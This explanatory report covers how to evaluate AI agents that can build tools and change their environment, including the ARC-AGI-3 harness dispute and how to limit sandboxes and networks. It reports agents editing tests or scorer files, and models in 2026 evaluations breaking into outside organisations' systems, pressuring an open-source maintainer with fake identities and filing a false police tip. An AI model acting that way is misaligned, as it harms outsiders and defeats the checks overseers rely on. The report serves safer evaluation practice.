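# Evaluating AI agents that can build their own tools and change their environment

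## What an agent evaluation measures when the agent can write code

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model on its own only produces text. The software, called a harness, sends the model instructions, carries out any action the model's text requests, such as opening a file or running a search, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task and checks whether it succeeds. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes these evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve complex problems such as debugging software. Evaluators use the results to track trends in what models can do and to inform decisions about using them.

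Many agents can write and run code, which complicates evaluation. They can build tools that the evaluator didn't supply and change the test environment, sometimes including the files that determine their score.

### The parts of an evaluation

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a standard for success. A model's output varies between runs, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial. The agent's tools are anything it can call to act or get information. Its environment is everything it can read or change, including files, installed packages, running processes, the network and accounts. Evaluators commonly put the environment inside a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that isolates the agent's code from the rest of the system. A budget limits the time, money or tokens (the word fragments models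 read and write) that a trial can use. At the end, a scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the trial succeeded.

Scorers often check the environment and ignore what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on evidence that the agent can alter.

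Changing any of these parts can change the score, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together". METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran one version of GPT-4 in four harnesses. The simplest passed the model's text to a command line or a Python interpreter. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Each of the four scores measures GPT-4 combined with a particular harness, rather than GPT-4 alone.

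*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a model with parameters θ coupled to a scaffold Σ, the paper's term for the harness of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Training changes the model from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, and edits to the surrounding code and text change the scaffold from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁. In a simple evaluation, both stay fixed for the length of the test, or the evaluator assumes they do. Once the agent can write code, Σ can change during the run. The evaluator chooses Σ₀, but the tools that finish the job may belong to a later Σₜ that the model partly wrote.

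(The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs tasks and records results; harness on its own means the software around the model. In January 2026 CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited the public to suggest terms that the field should standardise.)

### An example: two hundred files

Suppose an agent must report a shop's total sales from 200 files saved by an old till. Each file holds one day's sales in an undocumented binary format. Some bytes encode dates, others item numbers, and others amounts in cents, with no labels to tell them apart. The evaluator generated the files and so knows the correct total, which the scorer compares with the agent's answer.

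In the first version of the test, the agent has two tools. "Read file" displays the bytes of one file as text, and "calculator" evaluates one arithmetic expression. The agent may well work out the format by comparing a few files, but it must then apply what it has learned by hand to each of the 200 files. If displaying a file takes 4,000 tokens, reading all of them once takes 800,000. METR's budget in the 2024 report was 500,000 tokens per task, and METR counted the whole prompt again at every step because the model rereads the conversation each time. Counted this way, the first file uses 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the third 12,000. Fifteen files use 480,000, and the sixteenth exceeds the budget. Even with a better harness that dropped old files from the conversation, the agent could read at most 125.

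In the second version, the evaluator replaces both tools with a shell, a command line for running programs, and keeps everything else the same. The agent looks at three files (24,000 tokens on the same count), writes a thirty-line decoder, runs it on the whole folder, finds that it crashes on some files, fixes it and runs it again. A dozen such steps at roughly 15,000 tokens each add 180,000 tokens. The agent finishes with more than half its budget left, and the model never reads most of the files. The budget and counting rule are METR's, but the other numbers are invented.

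The model is the same in both versions. The failure in the first shows only that this agent could not both decipher the binary format and transcribe 200 files by reading them within 500,000 tokens. The model may still be able to decipher the format.

### Fixed and open toolsets

"Read file" and "calculator" make up a fixed toolset, meaning that the evaluator sets the list of tools and the agent has no general means of running code it writes. Adding the shell makes the toolset open. The number of tools does not determine whether a toolset is fixed or open. The simplest of METR's four harnesses, which METR labelled "basic", offered only Bash (a common shell) and Python. Its toolset was open, although it had the same number of tools as the fixed toolset in the first version of the till test.

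Many evaluations that seem to give the agent few tools do not strictly have a fixed toolset, because they include a shell. Shell access is close to standard. METR's (2024) guidelines for getting the best out of a model list the ability to run commands and see their output among the minimum an evaluator should provide. A strictly fixed toolset is a deliberate restriction, as in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games.

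A toolset can also be open without the evaluator intending it. An agent with one tool that edits files and another that runs a project's tests can write any program into a test file and have the machine execute it. A calculator that passes its input unchecked to a Python interpreter lets the agent run any Python code. Reviewing the tools one at a time will miss such cases. The evaluator has to consider the tools in combination and check whether the machine could run text from the model as code.

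The environment sets most of the limits on an open toolset. In a sandbox without network access, the agent can write a decoder but cannot download one. METR's fuller harnesses added file editing, browsing and vision. For an agent that already has a shell, a file editor is only a convenience, since shell commands can edit files. Vision adds more, because a script that measures an image's pixels is a poor substitute for a model that can take in the image directly.

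### Five things an agent may do with a shell

Access to a shell permits actions of quite different kinds, and an evaluator who lumps them together will have trouble interpreting the score.

| What the agent does | In the 200-file task | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a one-off command | Prints the first 64 bytes of one file | Some text in the record of the run |
| Writes a reusable tool | Saves a decoder as a script and calls it on file after file | A script, for the rest of the run |
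| Keeps a tool library | Stores the decoder with a description and finds it again when a later task uses the same format | Tools that outlast the task |
| Rewrites its own harness | Edits the code that shortens long outputs before the model reads them | A different agent |
| Alters the environment | Installs a package, starts a background process, or edits the file that holds the expected total | Different conditions for the rest of the test |

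Tool-making, in the strict sense, means writing a script or function in order to call it later. Typing a single command does not count, however long or clever it is. The distinction matters because an agent could solve the till task without making a tool, by typing one loop that decodes and sums all 200 files and saving nothing. That agent would beat the one with the calculator because it could run code, so its success would not be evidence of skill at building tools. When an agent does save a tool, evaluators can also test it on files that the agent never saw.

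In May 2023, three research groups published early versions of systems in which a language model writes functions for later use. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. The game returned errors and status messages, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether each program had done its job. Programs that passed went into a library, from which the system fetched the five most relevant for each new task. On four unfamiliar tasks in a fresh world, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with its library and 26 to 36 without it (plus one outright failure), though there were only three trials per task. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the work between two models. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three examples of a problem and checked it on three more, and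 the cheaper GPT-3.5 then called the function on new cases. This performed about as well as using GPT-4 in both roles and cost much less. *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separated writing a general tool from deciding how to apply it, and had the model repair its code using the error messages. ChatGPT solved 59.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, compared with 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program for each problem, which it could also repair. In all three projects the harness instructed the model to make tools, whereas a shell only allows it to.

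To build a tool library, an agent needs a shell and storage that persists between tasks. Evaluators who reset the sandbox after every task rule this out, even if unintentionally. To rewrite its harness, an agent needs access to the harness's code. Ren and colleagues treat changes to the full scaffold as a separate category from tool creation. The distinction is justified because adding a decoder gives the agent one more tool to call, whereas editing its own control logic may change how it behaves on every later step, as happens by design in self-rewriting agents.

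An agent's changes to its environment range from ordinary work, such as installing a package to parse dates, to tampering that invalidates the test, such as editing the file that holds the expected total. The agent may need no further permission to edit that file. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists shortcuts that models take, including disabling or removing failing test assertions and finding solution files left in the testing environment. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. One command can belong to two rows of the table. If the agent saves its decoder over a script that the scorer later runs, it has both made a tool and altered the test.

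### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. The techniques listed by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, include prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and placing the model in an agent harness. Giving the agent a shell is therefore already elicitation.

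METR's guidelines aim for a score that reflects what the model could do with plausible further improvement after training. METR gives several reasons for not testing the model exactly as it comes. Others may train the model further if someone steals it or its developer releases it. Even if neither happens, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and evaluators cannot easily estimate an upper limit on what they will find. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

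Tool-making shifts some of this work from the evaluator to the agent. METR's guidelines sort failed runs by how easily someone could fix the cause, a scheme METR presented as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested. One category, "tradeoffs", includes failures that a simple addition to the tools would fix on a particular task, but where nobody could feasibly build such an addition for every task. METR's example is a browsing tool that misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own extra logic. An agent with a shell can write that logic itself when it meets such a site. Whether it does so depends on the model's skill and on whether the model tries.

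The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score that plausible further elicitation would reach:

gap = reachable score − measured score

Evaluators can observe the measured score but can only estimate the reachable score. Suppose the agent succeeds in none of ten runs of the till task with the two fixed tools and in seven of ten with the shell. If the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for a user with an ordinary computer, the fixed-toolset score has a gap of about 70 percentage points. That estimate is very noisy with only ten runs per toolset, and the gap would be larger if better prompts would improve the shell agent's score. If the evaluator instead wants to know how the model will perform inside a product that offers only "read file" and "calculator", the shell is not a plausible addition, and its absence contributes nothing to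 the gap. The International Network's definition similarly allows elicitation to aim for the level of capability that matters for what the evaluator set out to measure, rather than the upper bound of what the model can do.

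## Choosing the question and the tools the agent is given

The same till score was misleading for one purpose and accurate for another, so an evaluator has to decide what the score is for before choosing the tools. Three questions cover most agent evaluations, and each needs a different setup.

One question an evaluation can answer is how models compare under a common interface. Every model then needs the same harness, instructions, tools and budget. The tools can be few or many. A test that gives every model a shell on equal terms is as fair as a test that gives none of them one, although the two might rank the models differently.

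Another question is what a user gets from the product as sold. Answering it requires running the model in the provider's own harness, with the memory settings and tools that customers receive, even though rival models then run under different conditions. Some providers help outsiders do this. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for third-party assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent.

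Evaluators who worry about dangerous abilities mostly ask what a determined user could get the model to do with more work. Such a user will give the model a shell, tell it to build whatever it needs, and perhaps spend weeks writing a harness for a single job. The test should therefore include at least a shell and a serious attempt at elicitation. Even then, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later write a better harness.

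| Condition | What the agent has | Question it suits | Risk in reading the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed toolset | Tools the evaluator lists, with no way to run its own code | How models compare; what users get from a product that is equally restricted | A failure may come from a missing tool |
| Shell | A command line and no advice about using it | How models compare; a first estimate for a determined user | A model that can build tools may not try |
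| Shell with encouragement to build tools | The same, plus instructions to write, save and reuse scripts | What a determined user could get | The wording may suit some models better than others |
| Provider's harness | The memory, settings and tools that the provider ships | What users get from the product | Differences between models include differences between harnesses |
| Harness optimised for the task | Prompts, tools and routines that someone designed for this kind of task | What a determined user could get | The score includes the designer's knowledge and may not carry over to other tasks |

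The rows can overlap, since a provider's harness may include a shell. The puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because people have run it under nearly all of these conditions, and some models' reported scores differ by more than forty points across them.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, and described in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, guess what the objects do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters,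 numbers and familiar symbols so that outside knowledge would be little help.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent finishes it in *a*, the agent's score for that level is

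S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. An unfinished level counts as zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, finishing the first three levels at human speed earns (1+2+3)/21, or 29%. Finishing all six with twice the human number of actions earns 25%. The figure for *h* comes from members of the public seeing the game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. (The technical paper's printed formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%. Its text gives 115%, as does the formula in *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games.)

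The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts only moves in the game as actions, and excludes tool calls and reasoning, so making tools could be very valuable. An agent that writes a simulator of a game can try ten thousand moves in it and pick the best route, and only the moves it then makes in the real game count.

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

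### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, the model receives the game state and can carry forward notes from its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and applies compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9% in the adapter, for $18,817. The foundation repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

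| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

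The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At equal effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness, and the adapter always cost less. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Differences of a point or two between adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize's testing policy provides for a single run with no averaging.

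The adapter changed what the model could remember, and none of this gap comes from tool-making. Both harnesses gave Astra a fixed toolset, the game's own controls, and neither let it run code. The testing policy keeps code execution off unless the published configuration declares it, though the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concedes that a provider could in principle run tools behind its own interface, where the foundation cannot see them.

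OpenAI had already explained why memory matters so much in these games. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of this low score to the official harness of the time. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A 64-by-64 board takes at least 4,096 characters, so Sol could see at most about 42 boards, though games can last hundreds of moves. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

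Neither post separates the effects of the two settings. In Astra's bottom row, the score rose by 61.5 points with reasoning set to "none", which should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may therefore account for much of the gain, but that is a guess from one pair of runs.

Mixing the two conditions can badly distort a comparison. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW corrected this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large. The problem remains. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists three models at 97% or higher from November 2026, including GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, but has no column for the harness. Faisal (2026),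 in the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the GPT-6.2 score to a provider adapter.

### What Astra built when it could run code

Even without code, Astra invented something close to a tool, a shorthand for each game that it used in its notes. Entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" described a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. But the model had to read the notes and carry out the steps itself, since no machine executed them.

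ARC Prize then ran Astra separately in PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University with a sandbox for running code. Astra made a set of tools for each game, including programs that parsed the board, modelled the game's state, searched for moves and planned routes. For more complex games, it wrote small software libraries. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra started with `maze_solver.py` for navigation, added the combat rules in `combat_solver.py`, and modelled the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. It used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against what the game displayed.

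This is tool-making in the strict sense, but the foundation's post gives no score for the runs. A score might not have shown much, because Astra had already reached 99.9% on the semi-private games without running code. Any benefit from its tools would have to show up as fewer actions, fewer tokens or a lower cost.

Earlier models leave more room. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness on the 25 public games with models that came before Astra. PRO-LONG takes an ordinary coding agent with a shell, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and adds a log file. The harness records every action and the resulting board in this file, which can grow to 320,000 lines. The agent searches it with code, so the model doesn't have to hold the whole history in its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once). The instructions, about thirty lines long, invite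 the agent to save "notes, state, or helper functions" but don't ask it to build a simulator.

With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as a plain coding agent and 41.2% with the log. Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% with the log. Claude Fable 5, which had a limit of 2,000 actions, averaged 94.6% and cost about $1,500.

To find out where GPT-5.5's score came from, Fox and colleagues kept the log and varied the tools for using it.

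| Tools the agent could use | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, at 11.1 points. Being able to save files is worth more than the final 2.9 points, since the agent could already write files with Python.

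Another experiment comes closer to measuring the value of keeping self-made tools. The researchers cleared the agent's workspace after every call, which deleted any scripts it had saved. With the log available, GPT-5.5's score barely moved, from 41.2% to 40.7%, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 points on each figure. Without the log, it fell by about four points. GPT-5.5 therefore gained a lot from running code on a complete history and, on average, very little from keeping its scripts. (The instructions describe the log as containing earlier tool calls, so the agent could perhaps have recovered some deleted code from there.)

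A self-made tool looks important in at least one game, although the average doesn't show it. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator without being told to, extended it as new levels introduced new mechanics, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs. The agent without the log averaged 34.2%, but it could also write code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect.

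Other harnesses require the agent to build a simulator. WorldModeler, built for Codex, has a prompt of about 600 lines telling the agent to write a Python model of each game and keep updating it. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with WorldModeler, about four points more than in PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Schema replaces Claude Code's usual tools with twelve of its own, including one that tests the agent's simulator against past moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of 98.98% with Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used Fable 5 to repeat every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Fox and colleagues rescored the released runs with a limit of 500 actions and got 84.4%, compared with 82.1% for the best of two PRO-LONG attempts per game.

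On these games, a harness built around simulators beat a shell with a full log by two to four points. This gap is surprisingly small, perhaps because the models were already writing simulators without being told to. A weaker model might need the instructions more.

The largest gain claimed for a shell on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the developers of a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Claude Opus 5 with PRO-LONG's design and basic tools for shell commands, search and files. The agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, or about 29 per game. Strands compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the difference cannot be credited to the scripts alone, because the official run had no shell or searchable log and used different games. It is also unclear which set of games is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier than the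 private ones, whereas ARC Prize now describes them in its testing policy as harder than the semi-private set.

### The dispute over minimal interfaces

ARC Prize argues for withholding tools because it wants to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and people still solved every game in the benchmark. Each score uses the testers' action counts. If an agent can search thousands of moves in a simulator before making one in the game, the ratio *h/a* no longer compares humans and agents under the same conditions. ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG's results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

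*ARC-AGI-3* also raises the concern that a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For a more realistic test, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from the Duke group that later wrote *PRO-LONG*, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* cites these results as clear evidence that engineered harnesses do not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't.

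Those two results don't support such a strong conclusion. According to the paper, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% was also a success on an unfamiliar game. BP35 didn't stay at zero, either. Fable 5 averaged 97.4% in PRO-LONG across all 25 public games, taking the better of up to two runs per game, and a zero on any one game would have limited that average to 96%. Purpose-built systems can also do well on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. The evidence from Opus 4.6 shows that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, which is a good reason to distrust a score from a handful of games.

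The foundation also argues that useful general techniques tend to move from external harnesses into the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's models. If this continues, a minimal test will still capture the improvements that matter, but later. The argument has some force, but it is little help to an evaluator who needs to know this year what people can do with a model already on sale.

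OpenAI's main complaint is that the common interface was not neutral. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act, and it keeps that reasoning in the conversation both in training and in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the models in a setup that these products don't use. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it is plausible that deleting the reasoning lowers the score, and the foundation's own runs with Astra are consistent with that.

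The complaint also casts doubt on some earlier diagnoses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces and found that models would beat a level and then fail to use what they should have learned from it. If the harness discarded the reasoning in those runs too, a model that was able to learn might have looked much the same.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, largely accepted the point about memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would bar harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general-purpose settings available to everyone who uses the provider's API. He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

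Chollet's rule doesn't obviously exclude a shell. Codex and Claude Code are general products that anyone can use, and nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. PRO-LONG itself would probably break the rule, because its instructions include two facts about the games that a bare shell with a generic prompt wouldn't give the agent: a rising score means a cleared level, and most games have a step limit.

Critics can go further and argue that the worry about human intelligence hidden in a harness applies only to tools that people supply, not to a simulator that the model wrote itself after a few dozen moves in a game it had never seen. Writing that simulator requires exploration and modelling, which are among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. A test that forbids it may be measuring how well a model does without running code what any sensible user would have it do in Python. Strands Agents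 says the official score shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

The foundation's best reply is the comparison with human testers, but this justifies withholding code better than it justifies deleting the model's reasoning. The testers had no Python, so withholding it puts the model in the same position, which is reasonable as long as the score is meant as a comparison with people. The critics have the stronger argument about memory, because the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move imposes a handicap that no person faced.

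Many evaluations have no such purpose. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games but later reached 42.4% on the public ones with a shell and a log file, so the first score would have badly misled an evaluator who wanted to know what a determined user could do with the model. That evaluator needs to include the shell in the test, regardless of what the human testers had. The adapter wouldn't be enough either, even for someone asking only about the product, because it reproduces the memory of ChatGPT and Codex but not Codex's ability to run code. Astra's 99.9% was therefore measured on a system somewhat weaker than the one a Codex customer has.

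## Setting up an environment the agent may change

An evaluator who gives an agent a shell also has to decide what the agent may change with it. Too many restrictions prevent the agent from building anything worth measuring, but too few may let it find the answer, edit its own score or reach people who never agreed to take part in a test.

The evaluator can work through the same five steps for everything the agent can reach:

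1. Start from the question. To learn what a determined user could do with the model, let the agent change whatever that user would let it change.
2. Ask what a change could affect beyond this run: the score, other runs, or people and systems outside the test. Restrict any change that could affect one of these, even if a real user wouldn't bother.
3. Enforce the restriction with something the agent cannot alter, and describe it accurately in the prompt.
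4. Record the changes that remain possible.
5. Before the first run, try to break each limit from inside the sandbox, and check that somebody can solve the task without breaking any.

Seven parts of the environment need a decision. (A sub-agent is a further copy of a model that the agent starts and gives work to. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the contents do.)

| Surface | What allowing changes adds | What forbidding them hides | How to record them |
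|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Evidence of whether the agent writes scripts and reuses them | Nearly all tool-making | Hash and copy the files before and after; log writes and deletions during the run |
| Packages | Evidence of whether it can find and use existing code | Ability to build on other people's work | List packages and versions before and after; keep copies of what it installed |
| Processes and sub-agents | Background jobs and parallel work | Ability to organise a long job | Log what started each process; count sub-agents' tokens in the budget |
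| Network | Downloads, documentation and outside services | What a user with a connection could get | Log destinations, times and volumes at a gateway outside the sandbox |
| Memory between runs | Evidence of whether tools pay off on later tasks | Any benefit from a tool library | Save a numbered copy of the store after each task |
| Accounts | Work that needs email, code hosting or a paid service | Ability to do that work | Issue separate credentials for each run; keep the service's activity log |
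| Scorer | Nothing, for most questions | Only the tendency to tamper, which a decoy scorer can test | Hash its code and data before and after; keep its input and verdict |

Snapshots taken before and after a run miss anything the agent created and deleted during it, such as a decoder it used once. The evaluator therefore needs a log of events as they happen, and their order can matter. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look routine, but together they weaken the check on the agent's work and expand what it can do.

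### Stated and enforced limits

To enforce a limit on internet use, rather than just state it in the prompt, evaluators can run the agent in a sandbox with no route to the internet. Gertler and colleagues class instructions as context that the model can see, and argue that any mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

Sandboxing and permissions are separate controls, although product descriptions often merge them. The sandbox limits what a process can technically reach, while permissions determine what the agent may do within that boundary without asking. Either can fail while the other works. An agent can delete files it needs without leaving the sandbox, and approval rules won't restrain a process that has already escaped.

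AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three kinds of isolation used with Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from damaging or escaping to the host machine, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. Giving the agent a shell removes most of the tooling isolation. Taking away its browsing tool, for example, achieves little if it can write a program that opens a connection, so evaluators have to rely on host and network isolation.

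A limit that exists only in the prompt may not keep an agent out of real systems. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, Anthropic learned of six in which models broke into the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

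The false statement probably did more harm than saying nothing would have, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against reading much into these differences, since the three models faced different situations. This account is also Anthropic's own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was still investigating in early October.

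Stated limits can still change behaviour a great deal. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. After an incident of its own, OpenAI wrote an evaluation that measured models' tendency to compromise infrastructure. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its usual system prompt. Gertler and colleagues point out that this result comes from the developer and applies to that one evaluation.

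Evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability often remove its safeguards. Anthropic had switched off the misuse filters it applies to its public models, and OpenAI had run its tests without the ChatGPT safeguards. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model can do, but it leaves no backup if the enforced limits fail. It is still worth telling the agent what its limits are, if only because the evaluator will want to score an agent that ignores a clear instruction differently from one that never received it.

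### Internet access

Whether to allow network access is the hardest of the seven decisions. A determined user has network access, and so does nearly every customer of a coding agent. With it, the agent can download an already debugged library, as most programmers would do first.

AISI allowed internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let the agents download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing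 it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The sandbox had an open route to the internet by design, so no agent escaped it. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so they broke no instruction about that either.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate for Mythos 5 is high, but it comes from one exercise with the developers' misuse filters off. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The fault doesn't explain every case, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. The 21% measures something different from Anthropic's much lower figure of six runs in 141,006. Anthropic counted break-ins across a large and varied collection of runs, many of which may never have involved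 a live connection, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single exercise where every run had a live connection.

The problem extends beyond hacking tests. In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had, among other things, submitted real forms and exploited a flaw in a university's server. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and stated limits typically have gaps like this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a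 TechCrunch report, Anthropic plans to keep the restriction until it is confident it can control and track its agents, and will drop some evaluations or move them offline.

Other evaluators may have been luckier or more careful. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

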